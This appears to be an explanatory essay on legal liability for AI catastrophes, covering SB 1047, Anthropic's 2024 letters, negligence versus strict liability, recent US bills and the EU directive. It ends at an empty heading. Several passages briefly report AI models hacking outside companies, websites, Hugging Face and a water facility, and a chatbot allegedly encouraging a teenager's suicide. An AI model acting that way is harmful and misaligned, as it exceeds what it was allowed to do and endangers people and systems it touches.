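# Liability for AI catastrophes: should the quality of a developer's safety process affect what it pays?

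## How liability works and where the proposal came from

Liability for AI catastrophes concerns who pays when an AI system causes mass deaths or very large property damage, or helps a person cause them. The most likely defendant is the developer, which here means a company that trains a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are developers, and each has written a safety protocol, a plan for testing its models, limiting access to them and responding to danger. A legislature could make a developer pay for any catastrophe its model brings about, or it could make payment depend on the developer's safety process, meaning how good the protocol was and how faithfully the company carried it out. Anthropic proposed a version of the second approach to the California legislature in July 2024, during the debate over a bill called SB 1047, and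 members of Congress have since written bills that also tie liability to the care a developer takes.

### Tort suits, negligence and strict liability

A tort is a wrong, other than a broken contract, for which the person harmed can sue. The person who sues is the plaintiff, and the person or company sued is the defendant. A plaintiff who wins gets money, mostly compensatory damages, which cover losses such as medical bills, lost wages, a ruined building and pain. If the defendant was much worse than careless, for example by acting maliciously or consciously disregarding other people's safety, a court may add punitive damages to punish the defendant and discourage others. A tort case cannot send the defendant to prison, and the plaintiff normally has to show only that each part of the claim is more likely true than not. American tort law is mostly state law. Judges developed much of it case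 by case, and a legislature can change it by statute.

Most suits over accidental harm allege negligence. Suppose a criminal uses a developer's model to break into the control system of a city's water plant, and thousands of residents fall ill. A resident who sues the developer for negligence has to prove four things. The first is duty, meaning that the developer owed an obligation of care to people like this resident, who may never have used its products. The second is breach, meaning that the developer did not take reasonable care, the precautions a sensible developer would have taken given the size and likelihood of the harm and the cost of avoiding it. The third is causation, which has two parts. The resident must show that the attack would probably have failed or done less damage if the developer had been careful, and that poisoned water is the kind of harm that made the carelessness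 dangerous. The fourth is loss. If the attack had harmed no one, the developer would owe the residents nothing in negligence, however careless it had been.

Under strict liability, the resident would not have to prove breach. The resident would still have to link the illness to the model, but the developer could not defend itself by showing that it had been careful. American courts apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to products with manufacturing flaws. Many states also use the term for claims about a product's design, though courts often decide those claims by asking whether a safer design was reasonably available, which is close to a negligence question.

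Courts award damages after the harm, so damages can prevent harm only if companies expect to pay them. For example, a model might have a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of damage, and a $10 million testing programme might halve that chance. The tests would cut expected damages (the chance multiplied by the loss) from $50 million to $25 million. A developer that was sure it would have to pay would run them even if it cared only about profit. Under negligence, skipping the tests would probably count as a breach, because they cost less than the expected harm they prevent. The developer would therefore run them, and would escape liability if the catastrophe happened anyway.

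All of this assumes that victims could prove their case and that the company could pay. Under strict liability, a company with only $1 billion to lose would skip the tests, because they would cost $10 million and reduce its expected payments by only $5 million. A state that does not trust deterrence can fine a developer or obtain a court order against it before any harm occurs, which is called pre-harm enforcement.

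### Anthropic's letter of July 2024

SB 1047 originally included a good deal of pre-harm enforcement. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, complaining of "a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen". The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and addressed mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. As of July 2024, the bill required developers to write a "safety and security protocol" to state standards, with enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause a catastrophe. The state could sue for large penalties if a protocol fell short, even if no one had been harmed. A new body, the Frontier Model Division, would help define the standards.

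In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) declined to support this version but promised its support if legislators made all the changes it listed. The company accepted the bill's premise, writing that the private sector lacks adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risk and that every frontier developer should have a protocol. Its main objection was that nobody yet knew what a good protocol contains. As evidence it cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which was the first in the industry and less than a year old. The company's leaders, including its chief executive, had worked on the draft for months, but the first attempt to apply the policy to a product launch still revealed many ambiguities. The company argued that a state agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily write the wrong practices into law.

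Anthropic's admission about its own policy makes this argument more credible than a general complaint about regulation. But Anthropic also had a stake in the bill, which would have regulated it, and a law that rewards developers for good protocols suits a company that already has one.

In place of the bill's standards, Anthropic proposed a framework with three parts:

1. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train must write and publish a safety protocol. The state neither prescribes nor enforces what is in it.
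2. Before any harm occurs, the state enforces only honesty and transparency. It makes sure that developers publish their protocols and do not misrepresent whether they follow them.
3. After a catastrophe, a developer shares liability if its protocol was weaker than best practice or the standards that applied, and if that weakness played a material part in what happened. This holds even if somebody else, such as a customer or a terrorist, partly brought the catastrophe about.

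The detailed amendments went a little further than the second part suggests. They let the state act before any harm occurred if a developer had failed to implement its own protocol or if a catastrophic risk was imminent.

Anthropic called the third part the core of the proposal and defended it by comparing AI developers with laptop manufacturers. If a terrorist plans an attack on a laptop, courts rightly don't hold the manufacturer liable, because it has no realistic way to prevent the misuse. In Anthropic's view, a developer can in principle train a model to refuse to take part in destruction, so it has a duty to investigate catastrophic uses of its model and take reasonable measures against them. In a negligence suit, this is an argument about duty, and it depends on a factual claim about what training can do. Where training can't reliably stop some kind of misuse, the developer looks more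 like the laptop manufacturer, except that it could still have restricted access to the model or not released it.

Anthropic saw several advantages in waiting for harm and then assigning responsibility. Developers know their technology better than a regulator does and can revise their precautions faster. Companies that doubt the danger could decline to guard against it, "though they do so at their own peril". But much of that peril falls on the public, since a sceptical developer that turns out to be wrong pays after people have died and may be unable to pay in full.

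Under the clause requested in the letter, if a catastrophe occurred, the quality of the developer's protocol would be "a factor in determining whether the developer exercised 'reasonable care.'" This is milder than the third part of the framework, under which a developer shares liability if its substandard protocol materially contributed to the catastrophe. Under the requested clause, a court would weigh the protocol along with other evidence of the developer's conduct, and a defect would make liability more likely but not certain.

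### The August amendments and the veto

The committee amended the bill in mid-August. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reviewed the new text clause by clause and found many changes along the lines Anthropic had suggested. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law, and a court would consider both the quality of a developer's protocol and whether the developer had followed it. The state could collect civil penalties only after actual harm or when risk was imminent. The amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division, the penalties for perjury and a rule on uniform pricing, and required developers to publish redacted versions of their protocols.

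Other requests failed. Developers still had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days Anthropic had wanted. Cloud providers still had to check the identity of large customers, and the state attorney general could still seek a court order against a developer before any harm occurred.

It is debatable how much the new clause on protocols would have added to existing law. Mowshowitz argued that a developer whose carelessness leads to a catastrophe already faces a lawsuit that it will probably lose, possibly with massive punitive damages. On this view, the bill changed the aftermath in two ways: the court would have a written protocol and risk assessment to examine, and the attorney general would have clear standing to sue. Anthropic's July letter also described the bill as mostly a way to strengthen and clarify tort law. But existing law may be weaker than Mowshowitz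 supposed. Two years later, Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents define who owes damages for harm by AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, or how careful their developers must be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told her it remains unsettled whether AI companies have any duty to secure their models against contributing to harm. If he is right, a court could reject a victim's claim for lack of such a duty before ever looking at the protocol, and a statute that established the duty would add a great deal to existing law.

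On 21 August Anthropic wrote again, in a letter from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to Governor Gavin Newsom. Anthropic (2024) placed the amended bill halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. The company now believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. It counted the link between a developer's liability and the quality of its protocol among the benefits. Its remaining worries included the attorney general's power to seek orders before harm occurred and the unclear split of duties between state officials and the private auditors whom developers would have to hire.

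In the August letter, Anthropic also explained why it did not think publication was enough. If developers only had to disclose their protocols, a company could announce very weak ones and face only public disapproval. Liability was one way to create a stronger incentive; Anthropic also mentioned private regulators and the regulation of insurance. It did not present developers' freedom to choose the content of their protocols as permanent. Detailed rules, like those for aircraft and cars, could make more sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two to three years. Two years have already passed, so anyone applying Anthropic's 2024 argument to a new bill has to show that best practices are still as unsettled as they were then.

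The legislature passed SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He did not discuss the liability clause, so the veto left open whether protocol quality should affect liability.

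### Whether a developer is liable, and how much it pays

Anthropic's proposal conflates two questions that a legislator has to answer separately. The first is whether a good safety process should free a developer from liability. The second is whether the quality of that process should change how much a liable developer pays.

Suppose a catastrophe causes $2 billion of losses. If process quality determines whether a developer is liable, a developer with a sound process pays nothing and one with a defective process pays $2 billion. If process quality determines only how much a developer pays, both pay something. The law might charge each of them $2 billion and add punitive damages for the careless one, or charge the careless one in full and the careful one less. The choice also affects victims. When the developer's process was sound, they recover nothing from the developer under the first rule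 and most or all of their losses under the second.

The clause that Anthropic requested concerns whether a developer is liable. The test for breach is reasonable care, and a court either finds a breach or does not. Compensatory damages then depend on the victim's loss, so a protocol with one serious gap leads to the same compensatory award as a sham protocol. But the third part of the framework has the developer "share liability" with whoever misused the model. In many states, a jury that finds several parties at fault assigns each a percentage, so a developer with a worse protocol could be assigned a larger share. Amodei wrote in August that the bill "connects their liability to the quality of their SSP" (the safety and security protocol), which could mean that quality affects whether developers are liable or how much they pay.

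The amended bill more clearly separated whether a developer was liable from how much it would pay. The quality of a developer's safety protocol counted towards whether it had taken reasonable care. According to Mowshowitz, the attorney general could seek a fine of 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones, regardless of the protocol's quality. For a model just above the $100 million threshold, a first fine would be about $10 million, while a catastrophe might cause $500 million or more in damage. Most of the money would therefore have had to come from damages. A very bad safety process could have increased those mainly through punitive damages, which existing law already allowed.

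### The question in 2026

Events have since made the choice more pressing. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that their frontier models had hacked outside companies and government websites (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). In one of several incidents during testing that summer, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Senior figures around President Trump responded that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to Eastland. Several members of Congress want to change that law, and some of their bills would make liability depend on the developer's care. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and make developers liable for harm from a "failure to exercise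 reasonable care" (Reason, *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, 2025). A newer bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy covers hacking by AI agents and would apply to a developer that lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack, according to 葉 (*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, 2026). Democrats, who won both chambers in November, are preparing further bills on liability and testing (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026). At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm instead urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, under which even an excellent protocol would be no defence.

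## Deciding whether care should count: negligence or strict liability

If Congress adopted strict liability, as Ohm recommended, no court would have to decide whether a developer's safety process was good enough. Legislators therefore have to choose between strict liability and negligence before writing any standard for safety protocols. Economists usually compare the two rules by asking what a company would do under each to minimize its own costs.

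### The Hand formula and a running example

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the employee in charge of it was away. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. Most precautions only make an accident less likely, so economists apply the formula to each additional precaution, which the law requires if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

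Suppose a developer is preparing to release a model that could cause a catastrophe with $10 billion of damage. It can choose one of three safety processes:

| Safety process | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | $0 | 2% | $200 million | $200 million |
| Sound | $40 million | 1% | $100 million | $140 million |
| Thorough | $100 million | 0.8% | $80 million | $180 million |

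Replacing the weak process with the sound one costs $40 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm, so the Hand formula requires it. The formula does not require the thorough process, which costs another $60 million and prevents only $20 million more in expected harm. Reasonable care therefore means the sound process, which also has the lowest total cost.

Assume that the developer could pay $10 billion, that victims could prove their case and that courts know these figures. Under strict liability, the developer bears the full amount in the last column, so it chooses the sound process. Under negligence, the weak process would cost it $200 million in expected damages. The sound process would cost $40 million and the thorough one $100 million, with no damages in either case, so the developer again chooses the sound process.

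The two rules lead to the same precautions but put the remaining risk on different people. Even with the sound process, the expected harm is $100 million, which falls on the developer under strict liability and on the victims under negligence.

### Whether to release the model at all

That $100 million matters when the developer decides whether to release the model. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, the economist Steven Shavell (1980) distinguished how carefully people do something risky from how much of it they do, which he called the level of activity. His model covers accidents that victims can do little to prevent. Let *x* be the injurer's care, *y* its level of activity and *l(x)* the expected accident losses per unit of activity. The net benefit to society is *a(x, y) − y·l(x)*, where *a(x, y)* is the injurer's own benefit after paying for care.

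Under strict liability, the injurer pays *y·l(x)* in damages, so its profit equals the net benefit to society and it chooses the best level of both care and activity. Under negligence, an injurer that meets the standard of care pays no damages, so it expands its activity until doing more brings it no benefit, even though each additional unit costs other people *l(x)*. Shavell gives the example of a taxi trade in which every driver is careful. Under negligence, fares don't include the cost of the accidents in which careful drivers still hit pedestrians, so people take too many taxis.

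In the running example, suppose the developer would earn $90 million from the model before paying for safety. Under negligence, it would make $50 million after paying for the sound process, so it would release the model. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $50 million and would hold the model back. If nobody else gains from the model, holding it back is the right decision, because release brings $90 million of benefits at a total cost of $140 million.

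Shavell thought that courts leave how much people do an activity out of the standard of care because they would struggle to decide how many miles a person should drive or how much an industry should produce. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), expects the same gap in AI cases. When an SUV hits someone, a court considers whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to others. A court would likewise check whether a developer had done the standard testing and safety training, but probably not whether it should have released a poorly understood model at all.

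The most detailed reply is *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that releasing a dangerous model can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for example, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Courts tolerate needless car trips because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving, but no such custom protects a company that releases a model with a serious chance of dangerous behaviour. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. In each case, the developer claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

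This weakens Weil's claim, but a drug that nobody should use is an easy case. In the example, a court would have to find the release unreasonable even though the developer had run every test the Hand formula required. To do that, it would need to know what the developer stood to earn and what everyone else stood to gain. Negligence would also have little effect on how many customers get access to a model or how many copies run at once, which are closer to Shavell's miles driven.

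A legislature that prefers negligence could narrow the gap by setting the standard of care above the Hand formula's level. Shavell showed that this is usually worthwhile, because costlier care discourages the activity. If the law required the thorough process, the developer in the example would lose $10 million by releasing the model, so it would not release it. But a developer with a more valuable model would release it anyway and spend an extra $60 million to prevent $20 million of harm. Shavell also mentioned a tax on the activity, which would discourage it without distorting the standard of care.

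### Benefits that the developer cannot charge for

Holding the model back was the better decision when only the developer gained from it. Suppose the model also brings $200 million of benefits to other people, perhaps because volunteers use it to repair widely used software. Release would bring $290 million of benefits at a cost of $140 million, so society would be better off with it. The developer would release the model under negligence, but under strict liability it would compare its own $90 million with $140 million and hold the model back. In this example, negligence leads to the better decision whenever the benefits to others exceed $50 million.

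This is Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability. He considers it especially serious for AI models because, like computers or the internet, they have so many uses. He also expects strict liability to change how models behave after release. Suppose a user asks which doses of a common medicine are safe. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer for self-harm, it would train the model to refuse far more often than is good for users as a whole.

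Shavell later answered this kind of objection by proposing that the state combine strict liability with subsidies for activities that benefit others. Weil has suggested the same for AI. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how a developer trains its model to respond to a particular request. Even a heavily subsidised company would save money by having the model refuse. The state would have to reward specific capabilities in specific circumstances, and he doubts that any legislature will set up such a scheme soon.

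Many of Ramakrishnan's examples involve one death or one theft. A statute that applied strict liability only to catastrophes would leave those cases to negligence, so it would give developers little reason to make models refuse questions about medicine. The objection is stronger for abilities such as finding flaws in software, which help both the people who protect a power grid and the people who attack it.

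### Precautions that a court would not consider

Shavell's argument about activity also applies to any precaution that courts leave out of the standard of care. His own example was research into safety technology. Suppose the developer could spend $5 million on research that would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.9%, preventing $10 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the research would save the developer $5 million overall. Under negligence, a developer that already had the sound process would owe nothing after a catastrophe, with or without the research, so the research would only cost it money. A court could treat the research as part of reasonable care, but only if it knew that the research was possible and roughly what it would achieve.

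Weil made a similar argument against Anthropic's July 2024 letter, which tied liability to best practice even though Anthropic itself said best practice was still being researched. He replied that a developer could follow every known best practice and still release a model that was too dangerous. He wants developers to pay whether or not they followed best practice, so that they use what they privately know about their models and wait for better safeguards when existing ones are too weak.

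In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, the law professor Bryan Choi (2024) accepts that strict liability forces companies to use whatever knowledge they have. But if developers do not know any affordable way to prevent a harm, strict liability just penalises them. That penalty can still be useful, since it discourages developers from releasing models they do not know how to make safe. Choi acknowledges this when he writes that critics who think AI is not ready for public release should prefer strict liability.

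Even if strict liability made developers pay for all the harm they cause, Weil expects them to underinvest in general safety research, because competitors can use the results for free. He suggests prizes and public funding for that work.

The liability rule also affects how much evidence a developer creates. Ramakrishnan considers a company that is deciding whether to publish its model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. If the company keeps the weights and lets customers use the model through its own servers, its logs may later prove that an attacker used it. If it publishes the weights, the danger is greater, but victims may be unable to show which model the attacker used. Both negligence and strict liability therefore give the company a reason to publish, but only negligence also gives it a reason not to, because a court might find publication careless.

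Victims also have more reason to investigate a company when they must prove fault. Some legal scholars prefer negligence because such investigations expose dangerous decisions and damage the reputations of the companies that made them. This advantage may be small for AI. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, has already alleged that OpenAI rushed the product out over the objections of its own safety researchers. Ramakrishnan thinks plaintiffs would look for such evidence even if they did not need it to win, because it can bring them larger awards.

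### When the court gets the standard wrong

Under negligence, the court's view of reasonable care determines what developers do. Its mistakes about which safety process was best therefore matter more than under strict liability, which doesn't require the court to judge the process.

If courts wrongly accepted the weak process, the developer would choose it and pay nothing, and the total expected cost would rise from $140 million to $200 million. If courts wrongly demanded the thorough process, the developer would choose it, because it would cost $100 million, while using the sound process and being found negligent would cost an expected $140 million. The total expected cost would then be $180 million. If meeting the standard cost more than $140 million, the developer would ignore it, choose the sound process and pay for any harm, as it would under strict liability.

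Developers may also be unsure what courts will demand. Richard Craswell and John Calfee found in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that such uncertainty can lead to too much care or too little. Better precautions make an accident less likely, and they also make a court less likely to find fault if one happens. The second effect can push a company to spend more than the precautions are worth to society. But if careless companies often escape liability, they have less reason to take care.

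Both outcomes can occur in the running example. Suppose that after a catastrophe a court would find fault with the weak process every time, the sound one 70% of the time and the thorough one 5% of the time. The developer's expected costs would be $200 million, $110 million and $104 million, so it would choose the thorough process and take too much care. If the chances were instead 30%, 25% and 20%, the expected costs would be $60 million, $65 million and $116 million, so it would choose the weak process.

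In this example, the developer would take too much care only if courts found fault with a sound process more than 60% of the time. It would take too little if courts missed most failures and had trouble telling a weak process from a sound one. Too little care seems more likely while few outsiders know how to judge a safety process. Choi notes that efforts to define reasonable software development have long failed to produce agreement, and that the US government, in its voluntary framework for managing AI risk, acknowledges a lack of consensus on how to measure that risk. He is more hopeful about AI than about software in general, because a fairly small group of companies builds the leading models using similar methods.

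If a finding of fault depends largely on luck, strict liability has a clear advantage because the developer can compare the three processes itself, without guessing what a jury will think. But errors in estimating the damage matter more under strict liability. If courts awarded $20 billion for a $10 billion catastrophe, a strictly liable developer would expect to pay $200 million even with the sound process, and might hold back a model that society should want. Under negligence, the excessive award would not affect a developer confident that its process met the standard.

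### Whether frontier AI is abnormally dangerous

Weil argues that courts should treat developing powerful and poorly understood AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting or keeping a pet tiger, and apply strict liability to it. He would add punitive damages to account for catastrophes too large for any company to pay for.

Shavell's 1980 article offers an economic explanation for this category. The law imposes strict liability when the dangerous activity is unusual enough to single out and the victims are leading ordinary lives. Liability for tiger attacks, for example, should discourage people from keeping tigers rather than discourage their neighbours from going outside. A catastrophe caused by AI would usually fit this description. If an attacker used a model to poison a city's water, the victims would only have been drinking tap water.

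Existing doctrine gives less support to strict liability for AI developers. Courts generally apply strict liability to people who use dangerous things, and other rules to those who sell them. They have treated the danger of a gun as coming from its misuse, for example, and a developer whose model helps a terrorist looks more like a gun seller than like someone who uses explosives. Weil argues that AI differs from guns because developers can build safeguards against misuse, whereas nobody can make a gun that works for self-defence but not for murder. That is a good reason to expect care from developers, but on its own it is a weaker reason to make them pay when good safeguards fail.

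Another obstacle is that courts usually require an abnormally dangerous activity to be uncommon. Under the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law written for judges, an activity in common usage cannot qualify. Ramakrishnan expects this to exclude more and more AI development as other companies build models with similar abilities. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), Shavell objected to this requirement in general. The argument about activity levels supports him, since a dangerous activity does not become safer when more companies take it up.

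A legislature could ignore these limits, but it would have to say which harms or models the rule covers. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can draw a clear line around abnormally dangerous abilities. If a model that can attack a power grid by itself qualifies, it is unclear whether a model that only finds flaws in complicated software should too. He thinks a court could draw the line only by weighing danger against usefulness, as it would in a negligence case anyway.

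Some proposals avoid much of this problem by basing strict liability on the type of harm instead of the model's abilities. In a statement to senators, Mackenzie Arnold recommended strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm while leaving negligence and product liability in place for everything else. It would also cancel contracts that force other companies to cover a frontier developer's losses. A developer that could pass its damages on to customers would have less reason to hold back a dangerous model. A court would still have to decide whether a developer's model had caused the harm, but it would not have to classify the model's abilities.

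### Ohm, Choi and Ball on the choice of rule

At the September hearing, Ohm was less opposed to existing law than a call for strict liability might suggest. As Roll Call reported, he told senators that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices could already provide a basis for holding AI companies accountable. He praised the common law as flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations. He was more doubtful about criminal law because some hacking offences require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote with human offenders in mind.

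Strict liability would avoid this difficulty. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers on its own initiative, the hospital would not have to prove that anyone intended the attack or carelessly failed to prevent it. But negligence does not require proof of intent either, and the flexibility that Ohm values is one of Ramakrishnan's main reasons for preferring negligence. A judge can adjust the duty of care to the type of model, how the developer released it and who misused it. Ohm's argument about criminal intent is therefore a good reason to use tort law, but it does not settle which tort rule to use.

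Choi favours negligence less for its incentives than for its focus on the people who build AI systems. He objects that most approaches to AI safety focus on the technology, such as the computing power used in training, and let engineers distance themselves from the harm it does. In a negligence case, lawyers examine how people designed, tested and maintained the system. Choi also thinks that courts see fault-based rules as fairer, and that this helps explain why product liability has moved gradually towards negligence.

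A supporter of strict liability can answer that a company that has to pay for every catastrophe will examine its engineers' work closely, and can do so before anyone is hurt. But this review would normally be private. If the public needs to learn who ignored a warning and why, a trial about fault has a value that a payment under strict liability lacks.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, is wary of expanding tort liability under either rule. He argues in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) that American innovation has flourished where liability was limited, as with rocket launches, COVID vaccines and above all software. He also warns that courts tend to expand liability over time, so a narrow rule for catastrophes might not stay narrow. But he does not think developers can rely on current law, since judges could extend liability to AI without a new statute. He considers several compromises,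 including protection from lawsuits for companies that follow industry best practice. He also proposes that AI developers and their business customers divide most risks by contract, perhaps with AI systems negotiating the terms.

Shavell's model shows why Ball's contract proposal would work better for customers than for strangers. When customers know how dangerous each seller's product is, they avoid the dangerous ones or pay less for them, so sellers have a reason to take care even without liability. Strangers can't influence sellers this way. In the running example, a developer that owed strangers nothing would choose the weak process, and the total expected cost would be $200 million, the worst of the three. Ball suggests that a contract could promise compensation to outsiders, but neither party would have much reason to include that promise unless the law would otherwise make them pay.

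Ball accepts that his contract system would not be enough for catastrophes such as an accidental pandemic. He also doubts that liability alone does much to prevent them, because managers tend not to think about such extreme losses. If he is right about how managers behave, the running example exaggerates the effect of both negligence and strict liability.

### Mixed rules and the European Union

A legislature can apply different rules to different kinds of AI harm. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that some uses of AI call for negligence and others for rules such as product liability, strict liability or schemes designed by legislatures. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, proposes a federal compensation scheme for some AI injuries, modelled on workers' compensation. Victims would receive set benefits without having to prove fault, and would give up their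 state tort claims. For financial and legal AI, he would rely mainly on existing duties of care and loyalty.

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but make it easier for victims to win when a model does something plainly unacceptable, such as stealing on its own initiative. A jury could infer carelessness from the behaviour itself, or the developer might have to prove it had been careful. This would help victims who cannot see the developer's records, but a sound safety process would still be a defence.

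Product liability also falls between the two rules, and it can penalize AI developers for adding safety measures. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, points out that developers usually program these measures with a goal, such as blocking harmful content. If a court treats every failure to reach that goal as a malfunction, the developer is strictly liable whenever a filter misses something, however well the filter was designed. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures. The problem arises because liability depends on a malfunction. If a developer had to pay for any catastrophe its model caused, with or without a filter, adding one would only reduce its expected liability.

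The European Union uses a form of strict product liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which became law in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect or the law requires, but they don't have to prove carelessness. In most cases, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence could be important for a frontier model whose dangers are poorly understood.

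The directive covers injuries to people and damage to their private property. Residents made ill by an attack on a water plant could bring a claim, but the company that owned the plant could not use the directive to recover repair costs. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

The EU's Product Liability Directive does apply to AI, contrary to Ball's claim in 2025 that Europe's new software liability rules did not apply to it at all. But the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, because it saw no prospect of agreement. It had proposed the directive in 2022 to help people who sue for negligence under national law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused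 the system's harmful output. Without the directive, Europeans who sue a developer for carelessness still depend on national negligence law.

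## Choosing what safety quality should change: fault, a shield or the amount

A legislature that wants care to count can still keep much of strict liability, because a court's judgment of a safety process can have several different consequences. Most proposals use one of four designs:

1. Evidence of fault: victims have to prove negligence, and a poor safety process helps them prove it.
2. A shield: a developer that meets conditions in the statute owes victims nothing.
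3. Adjusted compensation: a developer compensates the victims of any catastrophe it causes, but pays more if its process was poor or less if it was good.
4. Adjusted punishment: quality has no effect on compensation and matters only to punitive damages or to penalties that go to the state.

The running example can be used to test each of them. Its sound process costs $40 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion catastrophe from 2% to 1%, which makes it better for society than either the free weak process or the $100 million thorough one.

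### Poor quality as evidence of fault

If courts judge the process accurately, the evidence design works like ordinary negligence, and the developer chooses the sound process.

The AI LEAD Act takes this approach, using a test of reasonable care. The text on congress.wiki puts the burden of proof on the plaintiff. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official summary, *AI LEAD Act*, says that private parties, state attorneys general and the federal attorney general could sue. They could also sue over a failure to warn or a broken express warranty.

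The design depends heavily on how bad a safety process must be before the developer becomes liable. Roll Call reported that when Senator Hawley announced his bill on AI agents, he said he wanted AI companies to be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. That is a high bar, because recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a serious risk, which is much harder to prove than carelessness.

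Suppose the developer in the running example could also choose a patchy process, which costs $10 million and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1.8%. Choosing it would be negligent, because the sound process would cost $30 million more and prevent another $80 million of expected harm. Under a negligence test, the patchy process would therefore cost the developer $190 million in all, counting expected damages. But a court might well decide that a company with some safeguards was careless but not reckless. If only reckless developers had to pay damages, the patchy process would cost the developer just $10 million. The developer would choose it over the sound one, and the total expected cost would rise from $140 million to $190 million.

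A recklessness test can also reward ignorance. A developer that never tests whether its model can hack will find it easier to say that it did not consciously disregard the risk.

Hawley and Murphy's bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, seems to avoid both problems, at least for developers. Its test, which considers reasonable safeguards and what the developer should have known, is close to negligence, despite Hawley's language. As 葉 describes the bill, recklessness appears in the rule for operators (the people or companies that run an agent), who would be liable if they knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage.

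The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and would create both criminal and civil liability, as Graham reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Murphy said that executives could go to prison. That threat might influence even managers who expect a catastrophe to bankrupt their company. But the bill's subject is narrow. At the September hearing, Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos described an AI model that guided attackers into a water facility's control network and attempted more than 2,800 attacks on its login credentials. A hacking law could cover a case like that, but it would not help the victims of a model that explained how to make a biological weapon.

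Treating the protocol as evidence can discourage companies from making specific promises. If a company promises monthly tests and runs them every three months, the victims' lawyers will show the jury the promise. A company that promised only "appropriate" testing would give them less evidence to use, even if it tested less. American courts generally let juries see a company's internal rules but don't treat those rules as the standard of care, partly because they don't want to discourage companies from setting strict ones. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a broken promise still looks bad to a jury.

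### A shield for developers that meet stated conditions

A shield is valuable to developers because it makes the law predictable. Its effect on safety depends on what they have to do to qualify for it.

Suppose the only condition for the shield is a published safety report that costs $1 million. With the report included, the weak process would cost the developer $1 million and the sound process $41 million. The developer would owe no damages either way, so it would choose the weak process, and the total expected cost would be $201 million. With no liability law, the developer would also choose the weak process, but society would save the cost of the report.

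If a developer could earn the shield only by actually carrying out the sound process, the weak process would cost it $200 million and the sound one $40 million, as under negligence. Such a shield could even improve on negligence if courts often find fault with a sound process, since under negligence the developer may then choose the thorough process to be safe. A dependable shield for the sound process would remove that incentive and lower the total expected cost from $180 million to $140 million.

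#### Illinois SB 3444

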